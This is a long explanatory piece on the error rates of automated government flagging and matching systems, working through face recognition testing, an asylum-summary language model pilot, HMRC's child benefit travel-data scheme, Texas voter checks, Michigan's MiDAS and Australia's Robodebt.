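In 2024, Biometric Update's *UK data watchdog to investigate country's troubled immigration IT systems* described another Home Office database, with records on 177 million people, that had displayed identity details taken from different people. The Home Office put the problem at about 0.02%, which would be about 35,000 people if that is a share of everyone in the database.

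### Comparing one face with millions

Suppose Joan Mercer logs in to her benefit account with a selfie, which the software compares only with her passport photograph. This is one-to-one verification. Police use one-to-many identification when they search a whole gallery of photographs for a matching face.

A longer gallery gives the software more chances to find a lookalike. If f is the probability that photographs of two different people score above the threshold, and N is the number of photographs in the gallery, then for someone who isn't in it:

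chance of at least one false match = 1 − (1 − f)^N

The following table uses an f of one in a million, which would be a very good result for verification.

| Photographs in the gallery | Chance of at least one false match | Average number of false matches |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001% | 0.000001 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.001 |
| 180,000 | 16% | 0.18 |
| 16,500,000 | almost 100% | 16.5 |

The formula assumes that the comparisons are independent, which isn't quite true, because some faces resemble many others and a gallery may hold several photographs of the same person. But larger galleries still produce more false matches, so a police force that moves to one has to raise the threshold to keep false matches at the same level. The software then misses more of the people who are in the gallery.

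The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs a widely used public test of face recognition software. It uses separate terms for errors in verification and identification. In verification, the false match rate is the share of comparisons between different people that the software wrongly accepts. In identification, the false positive identification rate is the share of searches for people who are not in the database that return at least one candidate above the threshold. Quoting the false match rate for an identification system can make its error rate look thousands of times lower than it is.

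In August 2026 IDEMIA Public Security (2026), which sells face recognition software, announced that it had come first in all the mugshot searches in NIST's latest results, including one with a gallery of 12 million people. It also said it had cut its errors in visa and border searches by more than 40% compared with its 2025 entry. This suggests the best software is still improving. But a police force can't work out from a ranking and a relative improvement how many of its searches will go wrong, since a 40% cut could take the error rate from 1% to 0.6% or from 0.1% to 0.06%.

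ID Tech, a trade news site, reported in 2024 that NIST also tests face recognition software on harder photographs, including profile mugshots and low-quality webcam pictures, and measures how much more often the software misses people as their photographs age. A 2019 NIST report found that in at least 5% of images the software often ranked the right person first, but with a score so weak that true and false matches were indistinguishable, so a human had to decide. The software has advanced since then, so the 5% shouldn't be taken as current, but poor photographs will still produce some cases like this.

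### The test of the UK police database

UK police forces search for suspects in the Police National Database, which holds millions of custody photographs. In 2025 the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, published *Facial Recognition Technologies*, a report on its test of Cognitec FaceVACS-DBScan ID v5.5, the face recognition software that the database used. The report gives results for 401 volunteers from acting agencies and the police cadets. The testers mixed photographs of the volunteers into about 180,000 real custody photographs, with equal numbers of men and women and of Asian, Black and White people.

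In 3,513 searches for people who were in the gallery, with no threshold applied, the top candidate was the right person 3,510 times, or 99.9%. This figure doesn't measure accuracy for people who aren't in the gallery.

The testers therefore ran another 3,914 searches for people whose photographs were not in the gallery. The next table shows how often the software found people who were in the gallery and how often it returned a wrong candidate for people who weren't.

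| Threshold | Right person found | False positives, everyone | White people | Asian people | Black men | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 0.4% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 6.2% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 26.8% | 71.6% |

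False positive rates differed greatly between groups. At a threshold of 0.80, a search for a Black woman who wasn't in the gallery returned a wrong candidate almost 10% of the time, compared with 0.04% for White people. Younger people also had more false positives than those over 41. The figure for Black women is imprecise because it comes from only 60 women. NPL's standard error of 2.6 percentage points implies a plausible range of about 5% to 15%, but even 5% is more than a hundred times the figure for White people.

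The strictest threshold removed the false positives, but at 0.90 the software missed 17% of the Black men who were in the gallery and 1% of the Asian men. All the searches used photographs of about 400 people, so the test can't rule out a small false positive rate in a larger population.

A false positive in a police search directly harms someone in the gallery who looks like the person in the photograph and becomes a suspect. This is usually someone of the same sex and ethnicity as the person in the photograph. NPL therefore also estimated who would appear as the wrong top candidate if the police searched for people in proportion to arrests. In the figures it used, Black women made up about 1% of arrests and White men 69%.

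| | Share of arrests | Share of wrong top candidates, no threshold | Share of wrong top candidates, threshold 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black women | 1% | 4% | 9% |
| Black men | 9% | 10% | 16% |
| Asian men | 7% | 19% | 27% |
| White men | 69% | 47% | 29% |

The threshold increases Black women's share of the errors but reduces the number of them who become suspects by mistake. With the threshold, only 13% of searches for absent people return anyone, and the number of Black women wrongly returned as the top candidate falls from about four to about one per hundred such searches.

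These proportions would be different in the real database. NPL filled its gallery with equal numbers from each group, so a Black woman could be confused with about 30,000 images of other Black women. If the real database contains relatively fewer such images, the gap in false positives could be smaller.

The Home Office has since bought new software, which it says has "no statistically significant" bias, according to a press report reproduced by the AI Incident Database. This does not rule out a real difference between groups. At a threshold of 0.85, NPL recorded false positives in 1.2% of searches for Black women who were not in the database and none for White people who were not in it, but judged the group differences too small to be statistically significant. A test can easily miss a real difference if it includes few people or uses a strict threshold that leaves few errors to compare.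 Assessing the new software would require the error rates for each group and the number of people tested.

The results also reached the regulator late. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (5 December 2025), Deputy Commissioner Emily Keaney said the regulator had learned of the bias only the previous week, despite regular contact with the Home Office and police bodies.

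### From the laboratory to a real search

NPL's volunteers were mostly easy to recognise. Their photographs had about 200 pixels between the eyes, and the photographers retook any that were blurred or caught the person blinking. Some were selfies or had uneven lighting, but none resembled a grainy image of a hooded man filmed from above a shop door. NPL warns that scores change with image quality and that police may need to adjust the threshold. Police can't use the table above to predict the error rates after such an adjustment.

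Operators also have reasons to choose a lower threshold than the testers would. Lowering it from 0.80 to 0.75 finds an extra half a percent of the people who are in the gallery but makes false positives almost five times as common. A detective with no leads may still prefer the longer list. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that forces successfully lobbied to use the biased system after complaining that a more accurate version produced fewer potential suspects. Threshold numbers are also not comparable between products. When NPL tested another company's software, NEC's NeoFace, for live use, lowering the threshold to 0.58 or 0.56 produced more false positives and a significant imbalance against Black people, Computer Weekly reported in 2023.

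The real gallery is also much bigger than the one in the test. The Police National Database holds more than 16.5 million facial records, according to a briefing from POST, the UK Parliament's science office, while Wilding and Boffey give a figure of over 19 million custody photographs. Either number is roughly a hundred times the size of NPL's gallery. If the independence formula held, NPL's false positive rate would rise from 2.7% to about 93% at a threshold of 0.80, and from 0.2% to about 18% at 0.85. These estimates are crude, since the real gallery has a different mix of people, but they show why the laboratory rates can't simply be applied to it.

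Results also depend on the base rate, which here means the share of searched-for people who are in the gallery. If half of the suspects are in the gallery, only about 3% of the searches that return a candidate are for someone who isn't there. If one suspect in twenty is in it, that rises to 34%. These figures use NPL's rates at 0.80 and ignore the difference in gallery size.

Face recognition can work well in the field under the right conditions. During 2024–25, London's Metropolitan Police used live cameras to compare passers-by with a watchlist, at a threshold of 0.6. POST reports that 2,067 of the 2,077 alerts were correct and that they led to 962 arrests. The false positive rate was 0.0003% of the faces scanned, low enough to keep the false discovery rate at about 0.5% of alerts even though hardly anyone walking past was on the watchlist. The alert counts don't include wanted people who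 walked past without triggering an alert, and these results don't apply to searches of old images in a gallery of millions.

NPL also left out the officers who review the candidates. It says that more than one officer typically does this, and the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) says that all users of the database receive training, but neither fact shows how many wrong candidates the officers reject. Rejecting them is hard because the software has already picked out the most similar faces it could find, and a larger gallery is likely to contain a more convincing lookalike. An officer who only compares the two pictures has no independent evidence, much like the caseworker who rereads the same two income figures. Checking where the candidate was at the time of the offence would provide some, and police who skipped that kind of check have made wrongful arrests.

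### Summaries of asylum interviews

Language models are harder to score because a summary can be wrong in many ways. In 2024 the Home Office piloted a tool that used a language model to summarise transcripts of asylum interviews, which can run to 50 pages or more. A human decision-maker was still supposed to decide each claim in the usual way. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) covers 334 cases with the tool and 95 without it.

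Technical specialists read every summary before caseworkers could use it, and removed 9% of the summaries as inaccurate or incomplete. The error rate again depends on whether errors are counted per summary or per fact. If a summary contains 40 facts and the errors are independent, a 9% chance of at least one error corresponds to about one wrong or missing fact in every 400. A vendor could therefore describe the same tool as "99.8% accurate" per fact, even though a single missing fact may be the one an asylum seeker's claim depends on.

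The 9% could also be too low. *Outside the system* (2025), published by the London newspaper Byline Times, cites reporting by the news site Context that half of the caseworkers who tested the tool said it gave them incorrect information. The specialists had already removed the summaries they considered faulty, so the caseworkers may have applied a stricter standard or spotted mistakes that the specialists missed. In the Home Office's own survey, 23% of users were not fully confident in the summaries, but that is only about six of the 26 people who answered.

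*Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026), a paper from the digital rights campaign group Open Rights Group, points out that it is unknown how the faulty summaries were distributed by nationality, language and case complexity. The error rate could be much higher than the 9% average for people interviewed through an interpreter, for example. The Home Office found no significant difference in outcomes for the most common nationality, but it says the pilot was too small to test every characteristic.

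Caseworkers with a summary reviewed the transcripts 23 minutes faster on average, a saving of 32%. This saving doesn't account for the time the specialists spent checking the summaries. In a sample of decisions reviewed by assessors, a similar proportion met the quality standard with and without the tool. The Home Office concluded that the tool "did not impact on decision quality".

This conclusion goes too far, because the faulty summaries had been removed before the caseworkers could rely on them. At most, the pilot shows what happens when specialists check everything first. It was also so small that, even if the assessors had reviewed every logged case and about 90% had passed, the comparison would have had a margin of error of around seven percentage points. The evaluation reports that none of the 11 people interviewed felt the summaries had influenced their decisions, but someone with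 automation bias wouldn't necessarily notice it.

The tool went into regular use on 27 April 2026. The next day, in *Asylum*, the minister, Norris (2026), answered a member of Parliament who had asked how the Home Office would keep inaccurate or incomplete summaries from reaching caseworkers. He said that caseworkers must read all the evidence before deciding a claim and that the department regularly checks the quality of interviews and decisions. The department was still setting out how it would evaluate the tool and collect feedback. His answer did not mention specialists checking each summary first, as they had in the pilot.

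The model behind the tool may have improved since 2024, or the Home Office may have replaced it. But if the error rate is still 9%, 90 of every 1,000 summaries will be faulty, and caseworkers will have to catch them. They can check a statement in the summary by looking for it in the transcript, although the pilot version gave no references to help them find it. To notice that something is missing, they have to read the transcript, which takes up much of the time the tool is supposed to save.

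## Official recounts of people who were flagged

Laboratory testers already know the correct answers, but after an agency has acted on thousands of flags, someone has to check its files or ask the people flagged to find out which flags were right. The result is a false discovery rate, the share of flags that were wrong. This rate can vary greatly depending on when the count takes place and what the counters assume about people who never reply.

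### UK child benefit and the missing return flights

HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, pays child benefit to about 6.9 million families. A parent can claim for a newborn and have no further contact with HMRC until the child turns 16, so payments can continue for years if the family emigrates without telling anyone. In 2021 HMRC began asking the Home Office whether its international travel records could find these families. The National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog, reanalysed HMRC's case data in *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), the fullest account of what followed.

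The system matches claimants to travel records. HMRC sends the Home Office claimants' names, dates of birth, addresses and National Insurance numbers. The Home Office then tells HMRC which claimants' travel records suggest they have been out of the country for at least 12 weeks.

Those records consist mainly of passenger details that airlines submit before departure, so they show who planned to fly. The UK doesn't collect border data on people leaving, and its data on arrivals isn't in the systems the Home Office uses for sharing. A family could therefore seem to have emigrated because they cancelled a holiday, or because they flew out and came home by ferry. Some families in Northern Ireland had landed in Dublin and driven home across the border. The Detail, a news site, investigated the scheme with the Guardian. Its article *HMRC child benefit crackdown under investigation after thousands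 of families wrongly targeted* describes a mother who never boarded because her child had an epileptic seizure at the departure gate, and another who missed her trip to Portugal because she was in intensive care with sepsis.

HMRC knew that the data had gaps. The Home Office had advised that travel records could be used to start an enquiry but not to settle where someone lived. In the 2024 pilot, experienced compliance staff therefore began by looking up each match in Pay As You Earn (PAYE), the system employers use to deduct income tax from wages. If a claimant was still earning wages in the UK during or after the supposed absence, staff dropped the case and the payments continued. PAYE records gave HMRC the same kind of independent evidence that Joan Mercer's payslips would provide, without staff having to ask anyone for it.

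The check took some judgment because a payment in PAYE may be an occupational pension, which a retired person can draw in Spain, and a company director may be on a UK payroll while living elsewhere. The check also can't clear self-employed people, who are not in PAYE.

For the pilot, HMRC sent a random sample of 200,000 claimants to be matched against travel data and got back 4,262 matches. It dropped 79 for reasons such as the claimant having died, and investigated the rest. It found that 2,245 people were ineligible and 1,938 were eligible or still on a UK payroll. So the match flagged about 1% of the eligible people in the sample, yet 46% of the investigated flags were wrong, as Bayes' rule predicts when few people are ineligible. HMRC investigated only the matches, so the pilot gives no estimate of how many emigrants the travel data missed.

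### How a staffing gap removed the payroll check

HMRC had planned to run the national rollout with experienced staff from its tax credits work, but they weren't available in time. It used temporary staff instead, and judged the payroll check too complicated for them to carry out at the start. At a workshop in May 2025, operations staff, analysts and policy staff agreed to move the check to the end of the process, after HMRC had already stopped the claimant's money.

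No senior official was responsible for the whole scheme. HMRC's internal auditors later found that nobody had formally assessed the risks of the change or given it enough scrutiny. An assessment before the rollout had called the risk of such errors "remote" and "tolerable", according to The Detail's *HMRC deemed risk ‘remote’ before wrongly cutting child benefit for thousands*.

Two other changes made things worse. The Home Office searched the previous five years of travel instead of the previous 12 months, which raised the risk of flagging parents over an absence that ended before their child was born. HMRC hadn't planned this change and noticed it only after the rollout had begun. HMRC also wrote a new form for anyone who had travelled to the European Economic Area, a group it believes included most of the people it contacted. The form had 73 questions, up from 14 in the pilot, and HMRC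 had not tested it or consulted its own customer service specialists.

Between August and October 2025, HMRC opened 23,794 enquiries and suspended payments in all of them. It told the auditors that it had not used automated decision-making, because staff suspended each payment by hand. But the staff no longer had the main piece of evidence that could contradict a match, so their part was closer to nominal review than to vetting.

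The National Audit Office compared the two stages using HMRC's figures as of April 2026.

| | 2024 pilot | 2025 rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Matches investigated | 4,183 | 23,794 |
| Found ineligible | 2,245 (54%) | 9,010 (38%) |
| Found eligible after an enquiry | 1,411 (34%) | 8,829 (37%) |
| Cleared by the payroll check | 527 (13%) | 5,327 (22%) |
| Not yet settled | 0 | 628 (3%) |

Moving the payroll check from the start of the process to the end should not by itself have caused the fall from 54% to 38%, because both percentages include the people whom the check cleared. The auditors warn that the two stages are hard to compare for other reasons. The payroll check that HMRC brought back in late October was simpler than the pilot's and tended to favour claimants. HMRC also let people confirm their eligibility by telephone without documents. It attributes the lower percentage to the telephone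 option, which the auditors agree probably lowered the standard of evidence. The figures come from unaudited management data, and some claimants were still challenging their results.

The move did change how many people lost money before anyone had checked. In the pilot, the early check stopped 527 eligible people from losing payments, but HMRC wrongly suspended payments to the other 1,411, or 34% of all matches. In the rollout, the early check prevented no wrong suspensions, and they rose to 59% of matches.

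Still, an early payroll check would have prevented only 5,327 of the 14,156 wrong suspensions in the table. HMRC would have suspended the other 8,829 anyway, because its policy was to stop payments before asking questions. It had justified this policy with a pilot in which 61% of enquiries found an ineligible claimant, which means 39% of the people it suspended in the pilot were entitled to the money. HMRC could instead have asked first and waited a month before stopping payments. At 2026–27 rates, that would cost about £117 for a family with one child if the flag turned out to be right.

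### Eight thousand, fourteen thousand or seventeen thousand

The National Audit Office announced that HMRC had suspended payments to "over 8000" eligible claimants without warning. Six months earlier, newspapers had reported about 17,000. Neither number is a good estimate of how many eligible people lost their payments.

The lower figure appears to be the 8,829 people HMRC found eligible through an enquiry. It leaves out the 5,327 people cleared by the late payroll check, although HMRC had stopped their payments too. Adding them gives 14,156, or 59% of the total, the same percentage that appears in a note to the announcement.

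The higher figure was an interim count that HMRC later withdrew. *HMRC reinstates 17,000 frozen Child Benefit cases after checks error* (Dunton, 2026) reported that HMRC's chief executive, John-Paul Marks, had told MPs that 17,048 people had their payments reinstated by the end of December. Marks corrected the data in March because HMRC had wrongly included cases that it had screened but never opened as enquiries, according to Beyond the Vote's summary of his letter, *Correspondence from HMRC on update on Child Benefit compliance exercise* (2026). In September, Marks (2026) wrote to MPs again, restating the December count and updating the totals.

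| Date of the count | Eligible | Ineligible | Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025, as first reported | 17,048 | 1,109 | about 5,600 |
| December 2025, as restated | 12,800 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| March 2026 | 13,700 | 9,600 | about 500 |
| 27 July 2026 | 14,400 | 9,300 | about 100 |

The best current figure is therefore about 14,400 people, or roughly 61% of closed cases. The auditors' April count of ineligible people is slightly lower than HMRC's because the auditors treated 507 reopened cases as undecided.

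The recording error explains only part of the confusion. Even in the corrected data, 8% of the cases closed by December were ineligible, compared with 41% by February. People who still live in the UK ring up when they notice that their money has stopped, but HMRC closes the cases of people who have left much later because they often don't answer. Winter reports that only about 4% of the families were claiming wrongly counted the people who answered quickly and treated all the others as possibly innocent.

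HMRC's own forecasts were no better. In October, it said it was "confident that the majority have been suspended correctly", according to the advice site Revenuebenefits. In mid-November, an internal report still forecast that about 64% would be ineligible. *Child Benefit*, a ministerial answer (Tomlinson, 2025), put the number already confirmed as eligible by the end of November at 14,994. HMRC has since restated that figure as 10,800.

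The final count is also uncertain because HMRC ends payments to people who don't respond. Marks told MPs in January that it had deemed the non-responders in the open cases to have left the country. That is often a reasonable guess, especially when nobody complains about the lost payments, but a letter can go to an old address, and some parents may give up when they see 73 questions. The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume* reports that appeals overturned about 14% of the pilot's findings of ineligibility. In the rollout, the number of people HMRC counts as ineligible has already fallen by about 300 since February as claimants asked it to reconsider. HMRC must also have wrongly cleared some people, because a person living abroad could claim over the telephone to be at home.

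Northern Ireland had the worst results. HMRC opened 826 enquiries there and found 744 of the claimants eligible, a false discovery rate of 90%. The rate for the rest of the UK was about 60%. An HMRC director told MPs that the pilot had missed the problem because it probably included only about 140 cases from Northern Ireland.

### What HMRC saved and what it changed

HMRC calculates that the rollout saved £60 million, compared with an original assumption of £128 million for the first year. That is about £6,300 for each person it judged ineligible, or more than four years of child benefit for one child. The total must therefore cover far more than one year's payments, and it depends on assumptions about how long people would have kept claiming. It also doesn't subtract the cost of running the scheme, which included handling more than 22,500 calls from claimants. HMRC hasn't yet worked out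 the revised figure for that cost.

Before the rollout, HMRC forecast savings of £366 million over five years and a return of about £14 for every £1 spent. In September 2026 Marks told MPs to expect less than the roughly £350 million in the 2024 budget estimate. He hopes to limit the reduction by again searching a longer period of travel history, this time excluding absences from before the claim.

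By April 2026, HMRC had paid 51 claimants a total of £3,200 in compensation, about £63 each. It cited the low number of complaints as evidence about claimants' experience, but it could not tell the auditors how long people had waited to get their money back. The number of complaints may understate the problems, because parents who have just spent weeks getting their payments restored may not want to start another exchange of letters with the same office.

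HMRC restarted the scheme in March 2026 with a very different process. Claimants now get a month to reply before HMRC suspends payments, and another month before it decides. Staff check PAYE first, and the travel data includes ferries and Channel Tunnel trains. HMRC has excluded Northern Ireland claimants who travelled to Ireland, as well as cases where the child was born after the absence. The first form has at most 18 questions, and people can send their evidence online. HMRC initially opened only 50 cases a week, and a separate team checked how staff handled each one.

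By 27 July it had opened almost 4,100 new enquiries and closed about 650, of which almost half were ineligible. Marks compares this share with 39% in the first rollout. The comparison is premature, because only 16% of the new cases have closed, and in the first rollout the cases that closed early were very different from the later ones. If slow cases are again mostly ineligible, the final ineligible share could be much higher. But even if half of all flags are still wrong, each wrong flag should now do much less harm, because an eligible parent who replies in time keeps her money.

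### Citizens on a list of possible noncitizens

Systematic Alien Verification for Entitlements (SAVE) is a US government tool for checking people's citizenship or immigration status against federal records. In 2025 the Trump administration made it free for states and easier to search, and urged them to run their voter rolls through it. Texas did so that autumn, and its Secretary of State, whose office oversees elections, announced that the check had identified 2,724 "potential noncitizens" among more than 18 million voters.

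The state sent the names to county election officials, who wrote to the voters asking for documents. If a voter didn't answer within 30 days, the county cancelled the registration. As with child benefit, the agencies could rule against someone for not answering a letter, and the person flagged by the software had the burden of proof.

Counties soon found citizens on the list. The Texas Tribune (2025), with its partner Votebeat, reported that hundreds of those flagged had registered through the Texas Department of Public Safety (DPS), which issues driving licences. DPS asks applicants for proof of citizenship or lawful presence and keeps copies, but the state had not checked those copies before sending out the names. The registrar in Travis County, which includes Austin, asked the state to check them. Of the county's 97 flagged voters, 11 were being asked for proof of citizenship that they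 had already given the state.

Across Texas, 578 of the 2,724 proved to be citizens. The two main error rates could hardly be further apart:

false discovery rate = 578 / 2,724 = 21%

false positive rate ≈ 578 / 18,000,000 = 0.003%

The second figure means that the tool wrongly flagged about one citizen in 31,000. This low rate doesn't show that the flags were reliable, because even if all 2,724 people flagged had been citizens, the false positive rate would have been only 0.015%.

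The 21% is a minimum because it includes only people whose citizenship someone confirmed. A citizen who ignored the letter, never received it or couldn't find her birth certificate in time is not among the 578 unless an official found proof elsewhere. Driving licence records don't settle the matter, because someone who got a licence with a green card and later became a citizen may still be listed as a noncitizen. The true rate can't be 100%, though, because some flags were correct. Some counties found people who had truthfully written on their applications that they were not citizens, but whom local officials had registered by mistake.

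Christina Adkins, the state's elections director, defended the process in meetings with county officials. According to the Texas Tribune, she said counties had to investigate before cancelling anyone's registration because "no dataset is going to be 100% perfect". She also said DPS had to check each record by hand. Federal law restricts large-scale removals in the 90 days before a federal election, so the counties had only until early December to act before the March primary.

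The timing argument has some merit. When the state finally asked DPS to check the whole list, on 4 May 2026, DPS finished on 16 June. A six-week delay in October would have used up nearly all the time the counties had. But the state could have sent the names that were ready and held back the rest until after the primary, or told counties not to treat silence as proof during the check. Officials in some counties cancelled registrations before DPS had looked at any files.

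Adkins's other reason was that the state hadn't expected the driving licence records to differ much from SAVE, because DPS already uses SAVE. She later said that most of the SAVE data agreed with what DPS had. If one set of records partly depends on the other, their agreement is weak evidence that either is correct, since both could be out of date about the same newly naturalised citizen. The wrongly flagged voters were helped by the copy of a passport or birth certificate in the DPS file, which didn't come from SAVE.

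Jane Nelson, then the secretary of state, called free access to the tool "a game changer" when she announced the results. By April 2026 she was writing to the federal agency that runs it to question its accuracy, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). Officials in several other states have also said it wrongly flagged citizens.

After the DPS review, the state told counties to reinstate voters who had given proof of citizenship, without waiting for them to ask. Anyone else whose registration was cancelled because they hadn't replied could get it back immediately by showing proof, even at a polling place. That makes the error easier to reverse than most in this field, provided the voter learns of it and has the right document on election day. The Texas Tribune reported that it was still not known exactly how many registrations the counties had cancelled, or how many of those belonged to citizens.

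In June 2026 a federal judge blocked the overhauled version of SAVE, ruling that it violated privacy and voting rights. Another judge later ordered the government to restore access for Florida, Ohio, Iowa and Indiana because of an earlier settlement. Neither order stopped states from continuing to investigate voters the tool had already flagged. Both orders predate the Supreme Court's September 2026 ruling, so neither is a reliable guide to what states may do now.

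### Michigan's automated fraud findings

The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) went further than the child benefit and voter checks, because for some people a flag also counted as a finding of fraud. Michigan introduced the $46 million system to detect fraud in unemployment benefits and laid off agency staff to save money. *Technology and Public Law*, the opening chapter of an academic book on automated government, explains that MiDAS treated any discrepancy in a person's data as evidence of illegal conduct and then triggered a default finding against them. The chapter calls MiDAS an AI system but describes a set of fixed rules.

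A real discrepancy may not be fraud. An employer and a worker can report the same wages for different weeks, or the worker may misunderstand a question. A careful official might find that the worker owes some money back, or nothing, but a rule that equates a mismatch with dishonesty will classify the case as fraud.

According to *Technology and Public Law*, the system falsely accused more than 40,000 people between 2013 and 2015. The state seized tax refunds, took money from wages and charged penalties of 400% of the debt, plus interest. Some people reported fines of up to $100,000, and 1,100 filed for bankruptcy.

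The chapter puts the error rate at 93% and cites a 2016 audit of MiDAS by the state's auditor general. The chapter doesn't state how many findings that percentage is based on, who re-examined them or what counted as an error. Other accounts apply the 93% only to findings that the software made alone, and give about 44% for those in which staff had some part. If 93% of all fraud findings were wrong, the 40,000 figure implies a total of about 43,000 findings, but if the 93% covers only the fully automated ones, the total can't be worked out from it. Both percentages are best treated as reported figures with uncertain denominators.

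Even if both figures are exactly right, they don't show that human involvement halved the error rate. If the two groups began with the same mix of cases, 93 of every 100 people in each were innocent. To bring the share of wrong findings down to 44%, staff would have had to clear about 87 of those 93 without clearing any of the seven guilty people. An agency that had just laid off staff is unlikely to have been that accurate.

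More likely, the groups differed from the start. Software may have decided cases where the claimant missed a deadline or never saw the notice, while staff handled cases where somebody had replied or an employer had sent more evidence. Staff may also have worked on cases from a different period, or picked the ones that looked strongest. A fair test would randomly assign similar cases to software alone or to software with a reviewer, then have a third person decide them all again without knowing how each had been assigned.

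The 44% is also troubling because, if it is accurate, people took part in thousands of decisions and almost half of the resulting accusations were still false. "Some human involvement" could mean anything from a full investigation to a click. Without knowing how long staff spent on a case, or whether they could overrule the system, nobody can tell whether they really vetted the decisions.

In a 2017 settlement, the agency agreed to stop using the automated functions without human review, to reverse certain fraud findings and to issue refunds for them. In 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled that people could sue state agencies for damages over violations of their state constitutional rights. The state settled the resulting class action for $20 million in January 2023. An equal split among 40,000 people would be $500 each, but the settlement's rules determined who could claim and how much.

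### Housing benefit flags without a denominator

The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which runs most of the UK's benefits, uses a model to choose housing benefit claims for review. Big Brother Watch's *Computer says no* (2025) reports that the model wrongly flagged more than 200,000 people for possible fraud. Big Brother Watch is a campaign group that opposes this kind of profiling, and the number comes from its own investigation. According to the report, the model predicts risk from characteristics such as age, gender and number of dependants, so it is a risk score, unlike HMRC's travel match or the SAVE check.

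The group's account doesn't give the total number of claims the model flagged, so the number of innocent people flagged is not enough to calculate an error rate. If the model flagged 300,000 claims, 200,000 wrong flags would mean a false discovery rate of 67%, and if it flagged 2 million, the rate would be 10%. The account also omits the share of randomly selected claims that would contain errors, which is needed to judge whether the model helps the DWP find overpayments at all. A false discovery rate of 67% would be poor for a system that stops payments, but it could be a real improvement on random checks if only one claim in 20 contains an error.

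A flag triggers a "Full Case Review", in which the claimant must supply evidence about her circumstances. Many of the 200,000 may have faced no more than a few unpleasant weeks of gathering bank statements. Big Brother Watch says that thousands of people lost their benefits, at least for a time, because they didn't respond to a review quickly enough. It doesn't say how many of them were entitled to the money.

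One person it describes, under the name Maya, is a mother of three in Wandsworth, south London. The council stopped her housing benefit in 2021, and over three years she built up about £20,000 in rent arrears. The council tried to evict her, then admitted it had been wrong and paid her £19,281.06. Her lawyers believe the model flagged her claim, but the group doesn't report any record confirming this. Without one, Maya can't show that a flag led to the council's decision, though she can show that the decision was wrong.

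## Inquiries and court rulings on schemes that acted on unchecked output

Royal commissions, parliamentary committees and courts are better able than a recount to find out why an organisation acted on flags without checking them, because they can demand internal emails and question the people who wrote them. A recount can establish how many flags were wrong, but seldom why nobody checked them.

### Robodebt: a debt made from an average

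Australia's Department of Human Services ran the scheme popularly known as Robodebt from 2015 to 2019 to recover overpaid benefits. The scheme matched data and applied fixed rules, without machine learning. The department compared the earnings people had declared while on benefits with the pay their employers had reported to the tax office. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's financial regulator, notes that the department looked for overpayments as far back as the 2010–11 financial year.

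Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight, but the tax office had only a total for the period the employer declared, often a whole year. The department divided this total evenly across the fortnights in that period and treated the average as the person's actual earnings in each one.

Daniel, a hypothetical warehouse worker, earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the tax year and claims no benefit. He then loses his job, earns nothing for 13 fortnights and receives a benefit of A$500 in each. Under a simplified version of the rules, a claimant can earn A$150 a fortnight without penalty and loses 50 cents of benefit for every dollar above that.

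| While Daniel was on benefits | Actual | Averaged |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings per fortnight | A$0 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit he should have received per fortnight | A$500 | A$75 |
| Benefit he did receive per fortnight | A$500 | A$500 |
| Overpayment over 13 fortnights | A$0 | A$5,525 |

Daniel declared his income correctly every time, and his annual pay of A$26,000 is also correct. The debt comes entirely from the division:

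supposed debt = 13 × 0.5 × (26,000 / 26 − 150) = A$5,525

The department also added a 10% recovery fee to many debts, which would bring his to about A$6,080.

Averaging gives the right answer for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight, but for others it can overstate or understate the debt. A woman who is on benefits all year and earns A$300 in half of the fortnights and nothing in the rest averages A$150 a fortnight, so the calculation finds no overpayment even if she declared nothing and owes A$975.

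Peter Whiteford, a social policy professor who analysed income averaging for the later royal commission, explains in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that students were especially at risk from income averaging because the academic and tax years don't coincide. He found the method completely inconsistent with decades of social security policy. According to ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts*, he had raised the problem in 2017, when he thought the department "can't possibly have done that".

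### How the staff checks disappeared

Before Robodebt, compliance officers handled the cases, and the department used averages only in limited circumstances, often after the claimant had agreed that the average matched their real income. According to a passage from the royal commission's report, reposted by the business group Self-Employed Australia, Robodebt's predicted savings depended on moving almost the whole process online, and the aim was to "reduce (and preferably obviate) human involvement" at the department's end. Under Robodebt, the software applied the average automatically if a claimant didn't provide other evidence or the department didn't accept it.

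This also moved the burden of proof to claimants. Officers had previously been able to ask an employer for payslips when the figures disagreed, but now claimants had to find them, sometimes for a job that had ended five years earlier with a firm that no longer existed. If a claimant had moved house and never saw the letter, the department used the averaged figure by default. By late 2016 it was sending about 20,000 letters a week, roughly as many cases as its staff had previously handled in a year.

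IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes the royal commission's conclusion that "removing the human element, was a key factor in the harm". That conclusion is correct but incomplete, because an officer with only the software's figures would have reached the same A$5,525 for Daniel. The old process protected people because staff could obtain fortnightly evidence and didn't normally treat an average as proof without it.

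The department also marked the files of people it considered vulnerable, for example because of mental illness, but these markers could expire automatically without anyone speaking to the person. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that Services Australia, the department's successor, end any automatic expiry and require staff to contact the person before removing a marker.

### Warnings that stopped nobody

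In late 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers in the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the policy, advised that using averages to raise debts did not fit the legislation. The proposal that later went to the cabinet left out this legal problem. The royal commission found that officials had misled the cabinet about how the scheme would work.

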